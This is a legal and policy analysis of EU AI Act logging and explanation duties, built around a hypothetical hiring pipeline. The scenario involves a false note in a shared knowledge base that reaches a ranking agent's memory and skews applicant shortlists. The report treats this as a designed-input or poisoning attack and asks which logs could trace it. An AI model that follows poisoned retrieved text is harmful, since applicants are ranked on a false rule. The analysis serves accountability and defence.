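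With an ordinary log, the employer could say only that software ranked the applicants and a recruiter received the top six. The fuller record would also let the employer say that the software had wrongly treated another applicant's certificate as five years' experience. Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to the log itself.

An accurate explanation can also leave out the cause if it names the step where the outcome became inevitable instead of the step that changed it. Mahale points out that a reader could not tell from any record the Act requires which question an explanation answers. The employer should state which question it is answering.

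The right to an explanation took effect 16 months before the logging duty for hiring software. Mahale calls this a gap in the Act's calendar, because a deployer may owe an explanation while the records that could support it are still optional. The employer's Article 26(11) duty to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system also starts only in December 2027, so until then an applicant might not know there is anything to ask about.

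The Article 86 right is of doubtful use during those 16 months, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the amending law also postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also removes them from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, and therefore from Article 86. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment and that the legislature chose not to postpone Article 86. Articles 72 and 73 raise the same difficulty, because they also cover only high-risk systems and were not themselves postponed.

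### Who holds which part of the record

In the version with three companies, no one has the whole trail from the note to the shortlist.

| Record | Who has it | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, assembled contexts and memory writes | Software company | Article 19 |
| Copies of those logs that the employer exports | Employer | Article 26(6) |
| Upload and deletion of the note | Employer | Unclear, because the document system may not be part of the AI system |
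| Recruiter's final choice | Employer | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Instructions added by the model vendor, and any text it dropped | Model vendor | None under Articles 19 or 26 |

The software company can find every screening that received `chunk-512-3`, but it may not know that a contractor's account uploaded the note. The employer knows about the account but needs the software company's logs to trace the paragraph into the memory. Only the model vendor can confirm whether the model received the context exactly as the pipeline sent it.

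The duty to keep logs "under their control" therefore doesn't cover the vendor's records. The software company never had those records, and the vendor is neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. Vendors of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act to document the model, including its capabilities and limits, but these duties don't require them to record each customer's calls.

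The Act does not define "control." Logs that the software company stores on rented servers are presumably under its control, because it can still read and delete them. The position is less clear for call records that a vendor's dashboard lets customers download for 30 days. Those records might be under the software company's control during that time, which would oblige it to download them before they disappear. On a narrower reading, they belong to the vendor's service and the screening system never generated them. The software company should download them in either case, because an investigator will need them.

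Control of the logs also depends on where the software runs. If the employer installed the pipeline on its own machines, the software company might hold no logs, and then only the employer would have a duty to keep them. If the software company ran an open model on its own servers, it would control the model's records too.

When a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, to enforce access to it. According to Springlex, the AI Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. This can help the authority learn about the model, but it can't recover a call record that the vendor has already deleted.

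If the model vendor also makes the screening software, the AI Office supervises that company directly and can order it to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance. The employer would remain under its national authority.

### What a contract can fix

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply parts of it. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of parts, so the duty now explicitly covers the model vendor. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not mention logs by name, so the software company has to ask for them. Its contract should require the vendor to:

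- report the exact model version, and a version number for any instructions the vendor adds, with every reply;
- flag each call in which it shortened or summarised the context;
- keep its record of each call as long as the software company keeps the matching trace, or hand over a copy before deleting it;
- preserve records on request after an incident and supply them within a few days, in time for the 15-day report.

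A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer. The text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for supplier contracts, which could help smaller companies negotiate.

The duty to have a written agreement doesn't apply to suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the software company uses an open-source vector database, the supplier doesn't have to promise particular logging features, so the company has to add logging hooks itself.

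Article 25(4) also doesn't cover the contract between the software company and the employer. The employer should secure the right to export complete traces with their identifiers, freeze deletion after a complaint, and get help with replays. The contract should also specify what happens when the subscription ends. If the subscription ended in June 2028, the software company would still have to keep the spring logs for at least six months, but the employer might no longer be able to open them when an applicant asked for an explanation.

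A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another kind of system for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that set up a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19. The assistant's original provider would have to give the employer technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer should therefore read those terms before it builds anything.

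### Fines

Fines for logging failures can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* shows that this ceiling covers providers' duties under Article 16, which include building a compliant log and keeping it. The same ceiling covers deployers' duties under Article 26. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* shows that the better-known ceiling of €35 million or 7% is for prohibited practices, so it does not apply to a missing log. Giving authorities misleading information carries a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%.

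For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. A software company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million if it is in one of these groups, and up to €15 million otherwise.

Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of Articles 72, 73 and 86, because the list of duties with the €15 million ceiling omits them. The exception is when the AI Office is the supervisor, since the ceiling then covers every duty in the Act.

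The amendment also added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the list. The new entry covers "providers and operators". A model vendor probably counts as a provider, because the Act's definition includes companies that place general-purpose models on the market. A company that supplies only a search tool doesn't clearly fit either term, so it may have a duty to sign an agreement but face no fine under this entry if it refuses.

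## How the Act's logging duty is being interpreted

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events", but doesn't specify whether the log must include the text a system retrieved. Suppose the invented employer's log showed only that the ranking agent loaded a memory on 2 April. That entry describes an event, so it might comply. But without the memory's identifier or wording, nobody could trace the shortlist back to the contractor's note.

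The Act's logging duty has two plausible readings. On the narrow reading, the provider decides what to log as long as the system records events. On the broad reading, a provider whose system relies on retrieved text has to record that text, because the log can't serve its legal purposes without it. Courts have had no reason to choose between them, because the duty won't apply to hiring software until December 2027.

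### The case for the narrow reading

The narrow reading relies largely on what the Act leaves out. Mahale searched its provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems and found "traceability" only once, in Article 12(2), with no definition. The words "agent", "orchestration" and "reasoning" don't appear in those provisions.

Article 12(3) also counts against a duty to log retrieved text. It lists what the logs of biometric systems must contain, including the input data that produced a match. The legislature therefore knew how to require input logging and did so only for these systems.

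The purposes listed in Article 12(2) don't clearly fill this gap. Mahale followed the article's cross-references and found that none requires records of individual components. Article 79(1) is about whether the system as a whole presents a risk. Article 72 requires data on the system's performance and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. Mahale reads the Act as treating a pipeline of several models and tools as one system, so text that passes from the retriever to the ranking agent wouldn't count as such an interaction. A provider could log enough for these purposes and still not know which retrieval determined a contested decision.

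The required technical documentation doesn't provide this information either. Annex IV requires a description of how the system's components feed into one another. For the invented pipeline, that description would show that the ranking agent can read saved memories, but not that it read `memory-311` on 2 April.

These arguments establish that the Act does not expressly require a hiring system to log retrieved text, but not that a provider may log as little as it likes. The Act's minimum logging requirements for biometric systems don't limit what other systems may have to log. Article 12(2) also calls for the system's functioning to be traceable at a level that suits its purpose, and a log of only the final shortlist shows almost nothing about how the pipeline functioned. A search is an event in any ordinary sense of the word, so a provider can more easily defend omitting the text of a retrieved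 chunk than omitting the search itself.

### The case for the broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading can cite the same list of purposes, which includes identifying situations where the system may present a risk. Suppose certificate holders came first in 20% of the invented employer's logistics shortlists in February and 35% in late March. A log of outputs would show the increase, but not whether it was caused by a different group of applicants, a new model version or a false rule in the knowledge base.

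The dispute is therefore partly about whether "identifying" a risk includes finding its source. Article 12(2) doesn't say that it does, but Article 20 requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate the causes, and Article 73(6) requires an investigation after a serious incident. Mahale considers Article 73(6) the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to determine which part of a system caused an outcome, but points out that it doesn't specify any records for the investigation to use. The broad reading depends on inferring a duty to keep evidence from a duty to investigate. This inference is reasonable, though a court might hold that a provider only has to investigate with whatever records it has.

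The definition of input data in Article 3(33) includes retrieved chunks and probably saved memories. It gives only limited support for a duty to log them, because Article 12 mentions input data only in its paragraph on biometric systems. The definition matters more for the employer's separate duty to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant. Without a record of what the pipeline read, the employer would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

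Article 15(5) is more helpful. It requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs and, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The attacks it lists include poisoning training data and designing inputs to make a model err. If someone planted the contractor's note, it fits better as a designed input, because it was not training data.

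A provider could try to prevent such attacks without logging retrieved text, for example by having a person approve each upload. But once a false note gets through, the provider can't respond properly without knowing which screenings received it, which requires at least the identifiers of the retrieved items. Still, the duty applies only "where appropriate", and the article leaves the choice of measures open.

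The Act's human oversight requirement may be a better legal basis for structured logs than its logging duty. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, relies more on Article 14, which requires that people can understand and override a high-risk system, and does not claim that Article 12 requires a particular log structure. A provider can't use a record as evidence of effective oversight if it doesn't show whether someone could have intervened.

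The broad reading is most convincing if it means that the provider must record enough information to identify each item that reached the model and recover its text. None of these provisions requires the provider to copy every text into the log or make a run repeatable. Data protection law also weighs against keeping more text about applicants than the purpose requires.

### Two draft standards

Providers might expect the matter to be settled by a harmonised standard, a European standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the law once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. If such a standard specified what a log must contain, providers could follow it instead of arguing about the word "events".

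Mahale checked the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. The current request, from June 2025, devotes 32 words to record-keeping and instructs CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The Act leaves the detail to the standard, so referring back to the Act adds none. The Commission used the same formula for several other topics, so it did not single out logging. If the final standard requires providers to log retrieved text, the standards committee will have added that requirement without an explicit instruction from the legislature or the Commission.

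Committees are working on two linked standards for AI system logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content forms part of its requirements, so a provider would need both.

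StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a catalogue entry, describes the international draft as a set of capabilities and requirements with a supporting information model, for use with a risk management system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German technology association, summarises an earlier version clause by clause. In that version, the system writes log entries during routine operation, when automated performance or safety checks run, and when a person intervenes. Most of the information to log concerns errors, such as their severity, the operation that failed, and retries or recovery steps. Time stamps and component identifiers provide context.

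The earlier version also requires persistent storage and secure backups for legally required logs, and the organisation must decide who can read, write or delete them. An annex provides a sample data structure that providers can adapt. There is no fixed schema, so two compliant systems could produce very different logs.

A log focused on errors would miss the hypothetical incident, because every step succeeded. A provider could record these steps as routine operation, but VDE's summary mentions no duty to identify the retrieved text.

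CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May draft of prEN 18229-1. Its free preview includes the table of contents, introduction, scope and first definitions. According to the introduction, the draft links its general requirements to "levels of traceability", which suggests that some systems will need more detailed logs than others. The draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12(2), with headings for hazardous situations, substantial modifications, and monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

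The provider has to work out which events belong in each group. VDE reports that the provider does this through risk management, and the May draft has a heading for the "continual reassessment" of that choice. For the screening pipeline, the software company would list the hazards and then choose events that help people analyse each one.

No heading in the preview mentions prompts, retrieved text or memory. Input data has its own clause only in the part on remote biometric identification, as in the Act itself. Whether a provider needs to log retrieved text therefore appears to depend on which hazards it lists. The software company will need a record of retrievals to analyse the hazard of a poisoned knowledge base, but if it lists only biased scores and outages, it might follow the whole procedure without recording any retrieved text. The detailed clauses may be stricter than their headings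 suggest, but a provider shouldn't assume that following the procedure will produce a useful record of what was retrieved.

Neither document is ready for providers to rely on. Voting on the earlier international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ended on 10 February 2026, according to its cover. Smith reported in June that the text had reached the final-draft stage. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still listed the European version as a final draft. According to Mahale, the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 closed on 20 August. As of September, Mahale had found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, so the presumption of conformity was not yet available. The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the logging duty begins.

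### Who can follow the drafting

People outside the committees struggle to follow this work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing standardisation projects, and advises readers who want details to contact their national standards body. Rejected applicants and small employers are unlikely to do that, even though the standard may determine what evidence exists when they need it.

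The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, has investigated the process. According to the Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the complaint came from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group was concerned that private organisations were writing far-reaching rules and that the Commission was not doing enough to keep the process open and accountable.

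On 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparent procedures. Her office announced these suggestions on 27 November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). They don't change what either draft requires, but more openness could let outsiders check how the final standard treats retrieved text before it takes effect.

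The Commission must also produce a simplified technical documentation form for smaller companies and guidance on monitoring plans, which is due by September 2027. Mahale proposes using the monitoring plan to specify some of the records needed for replay, such as model and server versions and the outside data that a tool read. Guidance of this kind could clarify how much detail is expected, even if it did not settle what Article 12 legally requires.

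### What researchers would add to the log

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gap, but they disagree about what is missing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, focuses on the people who work with a system. It argues that when people and AI share a high-risk task, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for conformity. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

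The paper's schema would record when authority passes between a person and the system, whether the system keeps to its declared role, when someone checks its work and how they repair errors, and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice.

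For the invented employer, such a log would show whether the recruiter had questioned the ranking or simply accepted it, which the retriever's log can't show. The schema also includes "grounding signals", but these would help trace the false paragraph only if they identified the particular chunks and memories behind an output. The employer would therefore need both logs.

Janssen asks when a record is good enough to establish a specific legal fact. Let *D* be a yes-or-no question about particular events and *E* the available record. *E* can answer *D* only if some procedure *f* always gives the right answer from the record alone:

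```
f(E) = the true answer to D
```

No such procedure exists if two different histories would leave the same record but require different answers. Zhao's unlogged email example has the same structure, although Zhao was concerned with missing entries and Janssen with missing meaning.

Janssen argues that to answer questions about how events relate to one another, the record must show the relation itself, such as which text came from which source, and must label events and items in legally relevant terms. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a company deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the messages, which a plain list of reads and sends can't show.

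Similarly, in the hiring case, an authority might ask whether the pipeline used an unapproved rule to rank applicants. The provenance graph links the ranking to `memory-311` and then to `note-512`, but it doesn't mark the note as an informal contribution rather than approved hiring policy. The employer should add an approval status to each document's record, and the software should copy that status to every chunk.

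Janssen's criterion sets a minimum, and a record that meets it can still be incomplete or false. It also excludes broader judgements such as whether a system is fair, so a complete trail from note to shortlist would not settle a discrimination claim. Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving one panel of experts a plain action log, a second the same log with a provenance graph, and a third a graph with legal labels. If the panel with the plain log answers the relational questions as well as the panel with legal labels, the criterion is wrong or trivial for such cases. Janssen has not yet reported results.

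*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) considers what happens when agents keep separate logs that share no identifier for a decision. Solozobov rated four kinds of system against a six-part decision record. A system of fixed rules could complete five parts by design, while a system of agents could complete none.

Solozobov's remedy is to pass identifiers between agents, much like the trace context described earlier, and to record each agent's permissions. Solozobov estimates that this would let agent systems partly complete four of the six parts. The estimate assumes that every agent cooperates, but a commercial model vendor may not, and nobody has tested the proposal on a working system. Mahale recommends a similar shared identifier and also recommends that the provider document who holds each part of the trail.

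Sector-specific work shows that much about logging is still a matter of choice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. It has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, including whether the provider logs "metadata only or full payload", whether the log records the role of outside models, and whether the provider keeps a snapshot of the input when it detects a risk.

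These questions help a provider collect evidence, but they do not establish which answers the law requires. A provider that logs only metadata would have to explain how it could still reconstruct a risky event. The toolkit's example pipeline reads, scores and ranks CVs but has no shared knowledge base of hiring guidance, so an employer that has one should add its own question about retrieved text.

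In finance, Ren and colleagues compared the AI Act with a US record-keeping rule for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their clients. They concluded that neither makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved context, memory changes or reasoning. They also reviewed statements from financial supervisors, including a February 2026 briefing in which the EU's securities regulator held firms fully responsible for trading algorithms bought from others. None of the texts they reviewed prescribes a record format for agents, so a bank that used the hiring pipeline would still have to decide what its logs contain.

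### Claims that go beyond the text

Article 12 does not expressly require tamper-proof logs, though some descriptions of it present this good practice as law. Its list of purposes does not prescribe a hash chain, a signature or write-once storage. By contrast, the US rule that Ren and colleagues examined requires firms to keep electronic records either on write-once storage or with an audit trail that lets them recreate altered or deleted records.

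*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs in its checks for compliance with the Act. It lists this check under human oversight and takes it from an audit manual, so the check is a recommended way to meet a legal duty. The May draft of prEN 18229-1 has a heading on log protection, so the final standard may require some safeguards. A provider may also need such safeguards to meet the Act's general cybersecurity requirements.

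Article 12 does not expressly require a system to record every prompt and reply. Punzi and colleagues ask whether a log allows "a full reconstruction of each event" and attribute that requirement to Article 20. Article 20 requires a provider to investigate the causes of a known risk, which supports the broad reading. But it does not specify a complete record of every run, so it does not settle the dispute.

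Following either draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970 or prEN 18229-1, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act until the Official Journal cites a relevant standard. This holds even if a vendor advertises its product as compliant because it follows one of them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not show that a product complies either because, as Janssen points out, that standard does not define what a runtime record must contain.

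The logging duty also doesn't apply to every AI agent. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so a trading agent may fall outside Article 12. The invented pipeline falls under Article 12 because it evaluates job applicants, regardless of whether it uses an agent.

The Act doesn't mention retrieved text, but a provider may still have to keep it, because the retention duty covers logs that the system generates automatically. If the screening pipeline already writes retrieved text into those logs, the provider should assume that the six-month minimum applies to it, unless data protection law requires otherwise. Moving the text to a separate store would not clearly remove that duty, especially if the log can't be understood without the text.

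### Three versions of the screening log

The hypothetical software company could build three versions of the log. The first keeps only the time, user, status and output of each job. The second also records the identifier, version and hash of every item in each model call, including chunks, memories and summaries. The third keeps the complete context and everything needed to repeat a run, such as sampling settings, random keys and server details.

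| Version | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Doubtful | Fails |
| References to chunks and other items | Probably complies | Probably complies if the referenced text remains available |
| Full replayable record | Complies, with more detail than necessary | Complies, with more detail than necessary |

These judgements cover only the content of the log. Any version could still break the rules on retention or data protection.

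A provider could argue that logging only outputs is enough, because each completed job is an event and a record of outputs lets people monitor the system. This argument is weak for a pipeline with 12 model calls per screening, because the log would not show how any call contributed to the result. On the broad reading, the argument clearly fails, because the employer could not find the false memory or the other screenings that had loaded it.

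A log that stores references records the pipeline's operation in enough detail for the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, the employer must also be able to recover the text behind each reference, even after someone deletes the source. Mahale's proposed specification would therefore allow hashes in a log only if the matching content remains retrievable throughout the retention period.

A log that referenced only knowledge-base chunks would have omitted the memory behind the April ranking. The software company must record every kind of text that enters the context and link each memory to its sources.

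**A full replayable record** would give the investigator the best chance of testing what caused the ranking. But Mahale, who argues for such records, finds no provision in the Act that requires them. They would also hold more personal data. The software company could keep full records for a sample of runs, or for runs under investigation, if it has a clear reason and a deletion date. It would have to start recording before an incident.

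The second version is the sensible default, as long as the text remains recoverable. Storage costs too little to justify keeping only the outputs. The software company should also list poisoned text as a hazard in its risk analysis and explain there why it chose this level of detail. If prEN 18229-1 keeps its current approach, an assessor will need that analysis to judge whether the company chose the right events to log.
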